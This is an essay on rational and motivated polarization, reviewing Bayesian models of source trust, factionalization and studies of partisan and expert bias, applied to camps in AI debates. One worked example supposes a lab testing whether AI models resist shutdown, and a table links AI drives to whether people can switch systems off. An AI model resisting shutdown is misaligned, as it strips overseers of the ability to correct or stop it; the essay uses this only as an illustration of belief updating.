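Different premises about how reliable a source is can drive people apart even when they see the same evidence. Suppose two people are each 50% confident that the air pressure is low and disagree only about a barometer. One is 90% sure that it is reliable, and the other is 90% sure that it is faulty. They agree that a reliable barometer is right 90% of the time and that a faulty one is wrong 90% of the time. If the barometer reads "low", the first person should become 82% confident that the pressure is low, and the second only 18%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

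After a low barometer reading, people who already expected low pressure will also trust the barometer more. In Freeborn's simulations, beliefs about the pressure and the barometer started out independent but became correlated, and the population split into factions. The split depends on incomplete evidence, since enough evidence to settle every question, including the barometer's reliability, would bring people together. A company's report on its own AI model can have the same effect as the barometer reading. Someone who trusts the company may conclude that progress is fast, while someone who thinks the company exaggerates to attract investors may conclude nothing about progress and trust the company even less.

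People also trust sources that have seemed reliable to them. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people can even prefer sources on their own political side because they honestly infer that those sources are more likely to be right. A commenter in *ingroup deference*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this kind of inference, arguing that effective altruists' judgment deserves more weight because they were open to "sci-fi possibilities" early and such possibilities have increasingly come up since. That record is a reason to trust their judgment about the pace of technology, but not about every other subject.

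Finally, people with different training see different evidence. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) uses the case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the psychologist who ran the welfare experiments), who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean and statements that are true because of how the world is, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could predict which opinion he would acquire at each place. Students of machine learning and of sociology likewise read different papers about AI. Each may have good reasons for their views, given what they have read, but they have less reason to believe that they have read a fair sample.

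### Scientists who discount those who disagree

Trust is the explanation philosophers have modelled most closely. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) begins with a dispute over Lyme disease. Some physicians believe the disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics, and they treat patients for much longer. Most physicians disagree and point to controlled trials in which long treatment brought no benefit. Both groups want to help patients and can read the same articles, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think the majority are influenced by industry.

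In the model, a group of scientists choose between two treatments. They all know that treatment A works half the time and that treatment B works either slightly more or slightly less often, but they don't know which. B is in fact better. Each scientist starts with a random credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B on a fixed number of patients, the rest use A, and everyone sees all the results. Using A gives the sceptics no new information, so they learn about B only from scientists who already favour it.

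If the scientists take all results at face value, they always reach a consensus, usually the right one, though sometimes they all give up on B too early. O'Connor and Weatherall changed one thing. Their scientists are less sure that a reported result really occurred when the person reporting it has beliefs far from their own. To revise a belief on uncertain evidence, they use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

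P_f(H) = P_i(H given E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H given not-E) × P_f(not-E)

How far a scientist believes the report depends on a second formula:

P_f(E) = 1 − d × m × (1 − P_i(E))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | The hypothesis that B is better |
| E | The reported result, such as seven successes in ten trials |
| P_i and P_f | The scientist's credences before and after she hears the report |
| P_i(H given E) | The credence in H she would reach if she were certain of the result |
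| P_i(H given not-E) | The credence in H she would reach if she were certain that the result did not occur |
| d | The distance between her credence in H and the other scientist's |
| m | How fast her distrust grows with distance |

When d is 0, she is certain that the result occurred. As long as d × m is below 1, the two formulas together move her a fraction 1 − d × m of the way from her present credence to the one she would have if she trusted the report completely. When d × m reaches 1, P_f(E) equals P_i(E), so she learns nothing from the report. Beyond that point, the model has two versions. In one, she still ignores the report. In the other, called anti-updating, P_f(E) keeps falling until it reaches 0, and she treats the report as a reason to think that the result did not happen.

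Suppose Jill has a credence of 0.3 that B is better, that B works either 60% or 40% of the time, and that m is 2. She hears of seven successes in ten trials, a result about five times as likely if B is better. If she fully trusted the report, her credence would rise to 0.68. If she were certain that the result had not occurred, it would fall to 0.26. Before the report, she gave this exact result a probability of 0.09.

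| Source of the report | d × m | P_f(E) | Jill's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust, for comparison | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Ian, whose credence is 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Kay, whose credence is 0.9 (Jill ignores her) | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Kay, whose credence is 0.9 (Jill anti-updates) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.26 |

For Ian's report, the rule gives 0.68 × 0.46 + 0.26 × 0.54, or about 0.45. Jill has moved 40% of the way to full trust. The same result from Kay either leaves Jill's view unchanged or makes her more sceptical.

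Ian trusts his own result fully and rises from 0.6 to 0.88. He and Jill have both moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so she will trust him less next time. If he gets seven successes again, he will reach 0.97 and she will reach only 0.50. If she had trusted him fully, the same two results would have taken her to 0.92. Someone who started at 0.2 would have reached only 0.27 after Ian's first result, and would then be too far from him to learn anything more from him.

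O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model 1,000 times for each of many combinations of settings, with groups of 2 to 20 scientists. In the version without anti-updating, 50% of all runs ended in a permanent split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. These percentages depend on the settings they tried. More distrust led to more splits and left more people with the false belief. Even when distrust was too weak to cause a permanent split, groups took two to three times as long to agree. Anti-updating generally made the results worse.

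The exact shape of the trust formula made little difference. A permanent split requires a distance between beliefs beyond which one scientist's evidence no longer moves another scientist towards it. If colleagues with distant beliefs keep even a little influence, everyone agrees in the end. The model also assumes that everyone reports honest results, so distrust can never help. In real life it sometimes does, and it would have helped scientists who read the selective findings of the tobacco industry's research committee. The AI camps disagree about whether company research deserves that sort of suspicion, and the model cannot settle this because it assumes everyone is honest.

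### When trust depends on several questions

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models scientists who work on two unrelated problems at once and judge each other by their beliefs on both. The distance d is now the straight-line distance between two people's pairs of credences. If Jill and Ian differ by 0.3 on treatment B and agree on the other problem, d is still 0.3. If they also differ by 0.4 on the other problem, d is the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.5. With m at 2, Jill now ignores Ian's results on B altogether, although his work on B has not changed.

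In some runs, half the group began certain of one answer to the first problem and the other half of the opposite answer. Everyone started with random credences on the second problem. When the group split on the second problem, the split tended to follow the one on the first. Which side took which view varied from run to run, much as it did between the separate "worlds" of Macy and colleagues, except that these scientists could all see good evidence. The same calculation would apply if the starting difference were a fixed identity, such as party, instead of a belief.

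In other runs, the scientists began with random credences on both problems, and factions still formed. Their beliefs on the two problems always ended up more correlated than in comparison runs where they judged one another separately on each problem. The same happened with three problems, though the increase was usually smaller. Very strong distrust weakened the correlation because the group split into four factions, one for each combination of answers, instead of two. As before, greater distrust led to fewer true beliefs.

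These results depend on a rule under which disagreements add up, so a further question can push two people apart but never bring them closer together. Weatherall and O'Connor mention an alternative in which people base their trust on whichever question they agree about most. More questions would then give people more grounds for trust. Every pair of camps in the AI debate has something in common, so under this alternative they would go on learning from one another. The simulations show that the first rule is enough to produce factions, but they can't show which rule real researchers follow.

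Jill's case also complicates the factional hypothesis. The hypothesis is true of her, since she would have believed the same results if the people who tested treatment B had agreed with her about the other problem. But she dislikes nobody and wants only to know which treatment works.

### Should it worry someone to agree with her side about everything?

If factions can form by accident, then belonging to one may be a reason for doubt. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* develops this argument with nine claims from American politics, on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes, the minimum wage, guns and policing. A person's view on one claim does not seem to commit them to a view on the others. Yet in a survey of 406 people, a single left-right factor accounted for 44% of the variation in their answers.

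If a liberal is right about all nine issues, then conservatives who hold the opposite bundle are wrong about all nine, and ignorance alone would not explain this. On a difficult physics quiz, physicists' answers cluster around the truth and everyone else's are scattered. Someone who guesses at nine yes-or-no questions has only a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong. The conservatives would have to be "anti-reliable", meaning that something draws them to the false answer on many unrelated subjects. Joshi finds it hard to think of a realistic psychological process that would do this. He argues that both sides more likely hold their bundles for reasons that have little to do with the truth, or that both have seen a skewed selection of the evidence. A person who confidently holds either whole bundle should therefore become less confident.

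One reply is that one side may be more reliable. Joshi looks for a general weakness that could explain this, and finds none that clearly affects only one party. Conservatives are more sceptical of climate scientists, for instance, but their views on economic policy are often closer to those of economists. Lower intelligence would also predict scattered errors rather than consistent ones. He thinks a difference in moral outlook is a more promising explanation. According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, conservatives also respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberals respond mainly to care and fairness. Conservatives could be wrong on many subjects at once if these additional concerns distort moral judgment, or liberals could be if the concerns matter morally. Either side would have to show which is true before claiming to be more reliable. A camp in AI debates could similarly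 claim to understand the technology better, but this would support its opinions on neural networks more than its opinions on labour markets.

Another reply is that the questions share a premise. Joshi accepts that one core mistake can produce many others. For example, an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get the whole landing wrong. So Joshi's argument doesn't apply to libertarians or Marxists who derive their positions from one principle. But if nine positions rest on five separate principles, someone still has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five. People also need facts to get from principles to policies. Two people who both prioritize the poor can disagree about the minimum wage because they disagree about whether it destroys jobs.

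It is hard to tell from correlations alone whether a group of opinions rests on a shared premise. In an exchange in *Semi-Intellectual*, one side points out that among people who don't know what "left-wing" and "right-wing" currently stand for, the opinions under each label don't correlate, and concludes that people learn to combine them through socialization. The other side replies that knowledge of addition and knowledge of multiplication don't correlate among first-graders either, although the two are obviously connected. Opinions about AI could likewise be more correlated among specialists than among the public either because specialists see real connections or because they know what their camp thinks.

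Hedden objects to the argument itself in *The Rational Partisan*. The parties agree on many questions that nobody argues about, such as whether slavery should be illegal, so people can be wrong on every disputed question without tending to believe falsehoods in general. They may have followed a leader who is usually right but happened to be wrong on these questions.

Hedden supports this with a simple model. Suppose that people who think independently have a 60% chance of being right on each of ten unrelated questions. Each person has only a 0.6% chance of being right on all ten, but the all-correct set of answers is still more common than any other set. Among 10,000 such people, about 60 would hold it, about 40 would hold any given set with one error, and about one would be wrong on all ten. So independent thinkers cluster around the truth, and any other cluster consists of people who copied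 a leader. Someone who is at the centre of one of two clusters, and knows nothing else about the clusters, should raise their confidence that they are right on all ten questions from 0.6% to about 50%.

This is less of a refutation than it sounds, because on each question that divides the two clusters, her confidence should fall from 60% to about 50%, which is roughly what Joshi recommends. Hedden adds that she can be more confident if the direct evidence favours her side or if she knows that she worked out her answers herself. In a small field where everyone reads the same few papers and posts, few people can be sure they did. In his model, there would be about 400 people who miss by one answer alongside the 60 with perfect scores, whereas a leader's followers all give exactly the leader's answers. A camp whose members agree on every point therefore looks more like followers, although Hedden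 notes that the contrast disappears if followers copy only some of their leader's answers.

### Can a person reasonably foresee her own drift?

G. A. Cohen's choice of graduate school raises a harder problem, because he could predict how his own mind would change. On the standard Bayesian view, a reasonable person can't predict which way her opinion will move. If she expects the evidence to raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.7 on average, she should already be at 0.7. Yet predictable shifts are common. *polarization is not standard bayesian* argues that ideological sorting implies them, since people who move into a group often know roughly how their opinions will change.

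Dorst makes the strongest case that a predictable drift can be reasonable. He argues that the standard rule fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning a person can't be sure what it is reasonable to conclude from it. In his word-puzzle example, someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with gaps, which can be filled to make a word only if the coin landed heads. Haley has a few seconds to look, and when there is a word, she finds it half the time.

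| What happens | Probability | Haley's credence in a word, standard view | Haley's credence in a word, Dorst's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On the standard view, when Haley fails to find a word, she learns only that she failed, so her credence that the string contains one should drop to 1/3 whether or not it does. Dorst thinks that a string with a hidden word often looks word-like, and that she can respond to this hint without being sure that the hint is there. Her credence is then always at least as close to the truth as on the standard view, and sometimes closer. But it averages 0.58, so she can expect it to drift upwards from 0.5. Over a long series of puzzles, she could predict that she will become confident that well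 over half of the strings contain words, which she now doubts, even though she expects each look to make her more accurate.

Searching for a flaw in an argument is much the same. A flaw is clear once someone finds it, but someone who finds none can't be sure she hasn't missed one. People look harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with, so they come to disagree with them more, even though each search is a sensible attempt to learn something. An AI safety researcher and a sceptic who carefully read each other's papers could move apart in this way.

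Dorst sets a stricter standard than O'Connor and Weatherall, who call their scientists' rule justifiable but do not claim that it is rational. He requires that a person expect each revision to make her beliefs more accurate, and he lists their model among those that fail this test. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes his own argument and defends the standard Bayesian rule. The disagreement is over whether Haley can reasonably respond to a hint that she can't identify with certainty. A standard Bayesian would say that if she senses anything at all, the sensation is itself evidence, and that her beliefs would no longer drift predictably once she took it into account.

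If Dorst is right, an observer can't infer motivated reasoning just from seeing two people's opinions move apart in a predictable direction. But his argument defends how they revised their opinions more than the opinions they reached. Someone who knows she has searched mostly for flaws in one side's case has good reason to search just as hard for flaws in the other's.

### Linked and unlinked questions about AI

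Joshi's argument applies only to unrelated questions, and many questions about AI are related. Hedden defines two beliefs as unlinked if learning that one is true would not change the probability of the other, given only the evidence that bears directly on each. The definition excludes evidence about who believes what, because knowing that the same people hold two beliefs can make one seem to support the other.

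How urgently we need to prepare for advanced AI is linked to how fast AI progresses. Suppose everyone agrees that the probability that preparation is urgent is 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Someone who is 90% confident that progress is fast should then be 74% confident that preparation is urgent, while someone who is 10% confident that progress is fast should be 26% confident. They disagree widely about urgency because they disagree about speed, and neither needs to know what any camp thinks to reach their view.

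The speed of AI progress is not linked in this way to whether AI can have welfare. An AI system has welfare if things can go well or badly for it, as they can for an animal that feels pain. Fast progress would bring very capable systems sooner, but those systems might feel nothing. If the probability that AI can have welfare is 0.3 whether progress is fast or slow, the same two people should both have a credence of 0.3. They may disagree about welfare for other reasons, but their views on speed should not predict which of them thinks AI welfare is more likely.

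| Questions | Linked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will progress be? How urgent is preparation? | Yes | Fast progress leaves less time |
| Can present methods reach human-level AI? How soon will it arrive? | Yes | New methods would take time to discover |
| Will AI systems develop drives of their own? Can people switch them off? | Yes | A system with goals may have a reason to resist |
| How fast will progress be? Can AI have welfare? | No | Capability does not settle whether a system feels anything |
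| How much water do data centres use? Will AI systems develop drives of their own? | No | Cooling has no bearing on a system's goals |
| How biased are the tools used in prison sentencing? Could people switch off a far more capable system? | No | The faults of a simple scoring tool reveal little about control of an advanced system |

Small changes in wording can link two questions. Whether AI *can* have welfare doesn't depend on the speed of progress, but whether any AI system *will* have welfare by 2035 does, because the answer depends partly on what people have built by then. People's answers to two logically separate questions may also rest on the same unstated premise. Someone who thinks that a mind is nothing more than computation may be more likely to expect both rapid progress and machines with feelings. A survey could check this by also asking about that premise. If views on speed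 and welfare were no longer correlated among people who agreed about the nature of minds, the premise would explain the link.

Careful people's answers to linked questions should correlate, so such a correlation is not a sign of faction. A correlation between answers to unlinked questions is suspicious, but dislike of another camp is only one possible cause. Others are Jill's kind of trust, a lopsided education, deference to a respected colleague, and the departure of people who fit no camp. None of these involves ill will, but all of them can leave a person more confident than the evidence warrants. If a safety researcher expects fast progress and also thinks preparation is urgent, there is no reason for suspicion, because the two views are linked. If she also holds her camp's usual views on machine welfare, water use and sentencing tools, she has reason to follow Joshi's advice and read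 the best evidence from people who disagree with her on those topics.

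## How can loyalty to a group be told apart from honest disagreement?

People in different AI camps often judge the same study differently. They may be protecting their camps, or they may simply have believed different things before they read it. Only the first is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome rather than by its bearing on the truth. Bayes' rule helps to show what separates the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

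odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The weight of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by a likelihood ratio of 4.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%.

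Applied to a single piece of evidence, the factional hypothesis describes what the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls politically motivated reasoning, in which people choose the likelihood ratio to suit the beliefs of those who share their political outlook. Someone whose group denies a claim might give the evidence a ratio of 1, which leaves her odds unchanged, although she would have given it 4.5 if her group had accepted the claim.

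Kahan distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people weigh evidence by how well it fits what they already believe. The two are easy to confuse because a group's outlook also shapes its members' existing beliefs. They should be easier to tell apart on new questions, where people already belong to groups but have not yet formed beliefs.

### A sceptic who belongs to no camp

Suppose a laboratory tests whether AI models resist being shut down. Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that they do, and Omar thinks the chance is 90%. Neither belongs to a faction or cares which answer is right. Both are 80% confident that the test is sound. They agree that a sound test gives the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time.

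| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result: models resist shutdown | 10% | 90% |
| Before the result: the test is sound | 80% | 80% |
| Lab reports resistance: models resist shutdown | 34% | 98% |
| Lab reports resistance: the test is sound | 59% | 87% |
| Lab reports no resistance: models resist shutdown | 2% | 66% |
| Lab reports no resistance: the test is sound | 87% | 59% |

If models do resist, the probability that the lab reports resistance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82. If they don't, it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.18. The likelihood ratio is about 4.6, and both Ruth and Omar multiply their odds by it. But Ruth now trusts the test less, because a flawed test would explain a result she had thought unlikely. If the lab had reported no resistance, she would have trusted the test more. She finds fault with a study that contradicts her and would approve of one that agreed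 with her, which is what people accuse partisans of doing.

Suppose Lena thinks AI is as likely to resist shutdown as not, but her camp insists that AI will remain a tool. When the lab reports resistance, she lowers her confidence in the test from 80% to 59% because she dislikes the result. Her 50-50 starting view gave her no reason to find the result suspicious, so she should have kept her confidence in the test at 80% and multiplied her odds that AI will resist shutdown by 4.6. Instead, she multiplies them by only 2.8.

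An observer who sees only how people rate the test can't tell Ruth from Lena. To solve this identification problem, the observer has to know what each of them believed beforehand about the claim and the source.

### Kahan's experiment and its critics

Kahan uses the term identity-protective reasoning for people's tendency to defend the beliefs of groups that matter to who they are. His best-known test of it is in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013). People had to work out from a table of figures whether something had helped or done harm. Some saw a table about a new treatment for skin rashes, while others saw the same figures in a table about a ban on guns. The researchers also switched the labels, so that the same figures supported opposite conclusions.

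Kahan and colleagues gave people a problem that is harder than it looks, in one version about a skin rash treatment and in another about gun control. For example, if 150 of 200 treated patients recover and 50 of 60 untreated patients do, three times as many treated patients have recovered, but the recovery rate is 75% with the treatment and 83% without it. People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin rash version. On the gun control version, answers were less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was widest among the people who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people had used their skill selectively, to reach the result that suited their side. If this were generally true, AI researchers would be more factional than the public, because they are better at finding flaws.

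Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that experiments like this one often can't isolate the effect of a motive, because the treatment also changes something else that matters. Reversing a study's conclusion also changes how well the study fits what the reader already believes, as it did for Ruth. They make the same objection to experiments that change which party endorses a proposal, such as Cohen's with welfare programmes, because an endorsement can also provide information about the proposal.

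Kahan accepts some of this. He calls many study designs plainly invalid, including those that show only that people did not change their minds. Such people may have weighed the evidence properly but had strong reasons for their old view, or they may have heard the argument years ago and already taken it into account. But he thinks people who want the truth should weigh evidence by standards that don't depend on their existing beliefs. If those beliefs fully determine the weight they give evidence, they will never change their minds, and if the beliefs count in part, they will learn more slowly than they could. He also thinks loyalty shapes existing beliefs, so a researcher who adjusts for them may remove part of the effect she is looking for.

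Another strength of the gun control experiment is that participants had to say what the figures showed, so doubts about who collected them would not change the correct answer. The critics' best reply is probably that people work harder on a surprising answer. A diner checks a bill more carefully when it is higher than she expected, and the better she is at arithmetic, the more likely she is to find a mistake. People who are good with numbers could therefore split over the gun control figures because they expected different results, even if they had no preference between them.

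Later evidence gives the critics some support. *Reasoning about climate change* reports correlational work in which more sophisticated thinkers no longer showed more partisan bias once researchers controlled for people's prior beliefs about the climate. More reflective people relied more on those beliefs instead. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans solved problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, with conclusions that could be reversed. The two parties did about equally well on every version, although few topics were more partisan at the time. On some problems, people did much better with one conclusion than the other, so shared expectations may have affected their answers even though party did not.

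### How far should people move?

A cleaner approach is to compare how far someone changes her belief with how far she ought to. Researchers first ask how probable she thinks a claim is, then give her a message with a known chance of being true. If she starts at 50% and a message supporting the claim is right two times in three, she should end at 67%. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's political beliefs with a benchmark of this kind. They found little evidence that analytic thinkers strayed further from it in their own side's favour. Analytic thinkers generally ended up closer to it, the opposite of what Kahan's result would suggest.

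In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) describe an especially sharp test for motivated reasoning. A participant guesses a number, such as an unemployment rate, so that she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below her guess. She then reads a message saying that the truth is above it. The message comes from a source that is either always right or always wrong, and she doesn't know which. Since she thought "above" and "below" equally likely, each source had a 50% chance of saying "above". The message therefore gives her no evidence about which source she has, and her existing beliefs can't justify trusting it more or less. People still tend to trust messages that would move them towards what they would like to believe, which is strong evidence that motivated reasoning exists.

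But real information seldom comes with a known chance of being right. Little and Nunnari therefore designed a test that works with ordinary political arguments. In logarithms, Bayes' rule turns into addition:

log odds after = log odds before + weight of the endorsement + weight of the argument

If people judge a policy by adding the weight they give a party's endorsement to the weight they give an argument, the order in which they learn the two makes no difference to the total. So if people who learn which party supports a policy before they read an argument end up with a different opinion from people who learn it afterwards, the endorsement has probably changed how they read the argument.

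In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged six real ballot proposals. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully list either two Democrats for it and two Republicans against it, or the reverse. Support was about 12 points higher when a participant's own party appeared in favour than when the other party did. Reading an argument for a proposal instead of one against it raised support by only about 5.5 points. People also rated an argument about 10 points out of 100 more persuasive when it agreed with their existing view. Endorsements had no more effect when people saw them first, even though many observers would have taken the other results as signs of motivated reasoning. The estimated difference was slightly below zero, and the data rule out an increase of much more than one point.

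In the second experiment, another 1,500 people were assigned to write arguments for or against three of the proposals and could win a bonus for being persuasive. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it late, people who had to argue for a proposal ended up supporting it about 7 points more than people who had to argue against it. Among those who learned it early, the difference was nearly 12 points, which suggests that knowing they would have to defend a position changed how they read the information.

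People who felt strongly attached to their party were not noticeably more prone to this than others. Little and Nunnari therefore tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may process information in a more motivated way than ordinary voters. The same reasoning applies to prominent people in AI debates. Someone who has argued in public for years that AI is an existential risk, or that it isn't, usually knows which side she will argue before she reads a new paper.

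Hostility may also make people less likely to change their minds. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* draws the conclusion in its title from experiments on American health care reform. *The Fairest Test* describes counterarguments that researchers tailored to each person's beliefs. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones pushed them further towards their original view.

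The order test has limits. The ballot proposals had no firm connection with either party, and people may read arguments about abortion differently. The test also can't detect loyalty that affected only what someone believed at the start, and probably no other test can. Such a person would respond to new evidence just as Ruth does. But that person would also eventually change her mind if the evidence kept coming.

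### Payment for correct answers

To show loyalty, people may also say things they don't fully believe, which researchers call expressive responding. One way to detect it is to make it cost money. John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber did this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). They asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions where one answer makes one party look better, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president, and offered some of them small payments for correct answers. The payments cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%.

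Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found similar results in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015) when they asked people about economic conditions. Paying people for correct answers reduced the partisan gap, and so did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately, so some people apparently needed only a reminder that the question was about facts.

Someone who changes her answer for a dollar probably wasn't very confident in the first one. The effect of paying people for answering "don't know" suggests that many had no firm belief and used the question to cheer for their party. Survey gaps can therefore exaggerate how much two groups' beliefs differ. But payment is an imperfect test of belief, because it may lead people to guess what the researchers think is correct, and a small sum may not outweigh the pleasure of praising one's own side. Payment may also make people think harder, in which case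 some of them believed their first answer when they gave it.

It is also hard to apply to the main questions about AI, because nobody can pay out on whether people will lose control of AI until the answer is known. Bets and scored forecasts on nearer events are the best substitute. If a researcher's public warnings or reassurances are much stronger than the forecasts she is willing to have scored, some of the difference may be expressive.

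### Is one side more closed to evidence?

Each side in a dispute tends to think the other is the one that ignores evidence. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether this is true of conservatives, of both sides equally, or of people at the extremes. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together researchers who had published in support of each view. An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree, with questions and tests agreed in advance. (Forecasters who disagree about AI risk have tried one as well.)

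They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, and all considered only one fair: how much people revise a belief after seeing evidence for it. They picked statements in matched pairs, such as "The U.S. economy performs better under Democratic presidents" and a similar claim about Republican governors. They took their evidence from sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. A colleague with no published stake in the dispute did the analysis. In two studies, a total of 6,181 people rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence for it and rated it again.

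| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,455 | 3,726 |
| Average move towards the evidence, liberals | 20.4 points | 14.7 points |
| Average move towards the evidence, conservatives | 17.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Share who moved towards the evidence, by topic | 58–68% | 54–67% |
| Share who moved away from it, by topic | 18–25% | 11–17% |

Liberals and conservatives differed very little in each study, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. People with more extreme politics moved slightly less, by 1.0 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity in the combined data. Bowes and colleagues agreed on these numbers but interpreted them differently. Some saw a consistent but tiny tendency for conservatives to be more rigid, while others saw practically no difference between the two sides. They agreed that studying when people become rigid would be more useful than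 asking which side is worse.

This comparison can't show whether either side updated correctly, because the researchers compared the two sides with each other and not with a Bayesian benchmark. Point changes can also mislead, since Ruth moved 24 points and Omar only 8 even though both gave the same report the same weight. Some participants may also have raised their ratings because they guessed the researchers wanted them to. Still, most people moved towards the evidence on openly partisan claims, even claims about which party's supporters are more intolerant. Because such a carefully designed study found so little difference between American liberals and conservatives, a claim that one AI camp is far more closed-minded than another would need good evidence.

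### Are experts less prone?

Experts know more than voters and have professional reasons to be right, but they also have reputations to defend. A few experiments have tested them directly. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes a classic one in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Its two versions differed only in whether the activists were better or worse adjusted than other students. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript higher when the activists were better adjusted. In a more recent experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the design of a fictitious study on relations between majority and minority groups, and they rated it higher when its conclusion had left-liberal implications. Reviewers are supposed to judge methods whatever the result, so these findings are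 worrying for peer review. But Ruth would have done the same, so they don't show that loyalty was the cause.

In *Who said or what said?*, Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 quotations from prominent economists. They randomly changed the name attached to each quotation without telling participants, as they explain in Evonomics. Economists agreed less with the same words when the name belonged to someone outside the mainstream, or when there was no name at all.

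An economist's name can be a reasonable clue to the quality of a claim, because a respected economist may be right more often. Javdani and Chang tried to rule this explanation out with three checks. If economists used the name only as a clue to quality, they should be less confident in their judgment when it was missing, rely on it less in their own field, and respond to it in much the same way whatever their politics. Instead, changing or removing the name had no effect on reported confidence. The change affected specialists and non-specialists similarly, and its effect varied substantially with political orientation.

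The checks make a purely innocent explanation less likely, but none is decisive. An economist can be just as confident in a lower rating as in a higher one. Specialists know more about their subject, but also about which colleagues are reliable. Economists on the left and right may honestly disagree about who has been right in the past, much as O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists trust colleagues who share their beliefs. The meaning of a statement can also depend on who makes it, since a call for "free markets" may imply different policies from a libertarian than from a socialist. And an economist who overrates famous names is biased, but she isn't necessarily loyal to a faction. Javdani and Chang treat deference to authority and ideological bias as related problems, and they have since run a similar experiment on 2,735 economics students in ten countries. LISER's *Are economics students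 more influenced by source authority than argument substance* uses the term "authority bias effect" in its summary.

In the most ambitious test, Borjas and Breznau checked whether researchers' politics matched the estimates they had produced in a full analysis. They used an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

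| | Teams for immigration | Teams against immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, unadjusted | 0.014 | −0.019 |
| Share of estimates significantly positive | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| Share of estimates significantly negative | 2.8% | 11.9% |

(A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social programmes.)

The raw averages for pro- and anti-immigration teams were close. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and experience, the difference grew to 0.085, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of estimates to the 63rd. They traced about two-thirds of this difference to combinations of five choices, including whether to measure immigration as the share of people born abroad or as yearly arrivals, and which countries and survey years to use. Each choice was defensible, but only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that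 gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive. Other participants, who reviewed the research plans without knowing the teams' identities or results, gave moderate teams the highest scores.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the finding but argue that it depends on a coding error. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), Borjas and Breznau sorted teams into such narrow categories of discipline that four teams each had a category to themselves. The adjustment for discipline then accounted for everything distinctive about those teams, so they contributed nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. The four teams' 80 estimates contradict the hypothesis, and when Auspurg and Brüderl included them,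 the effect was no longer statistically significant. They ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny any coding error in their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, and stand by their conclusions. Their original article had also reported 883 versions of the analysis, 88% of which showed an effect, though by a looser standard of significance. So two pairs of researchers have each run many checks on the same data and reached opposite conclusions.

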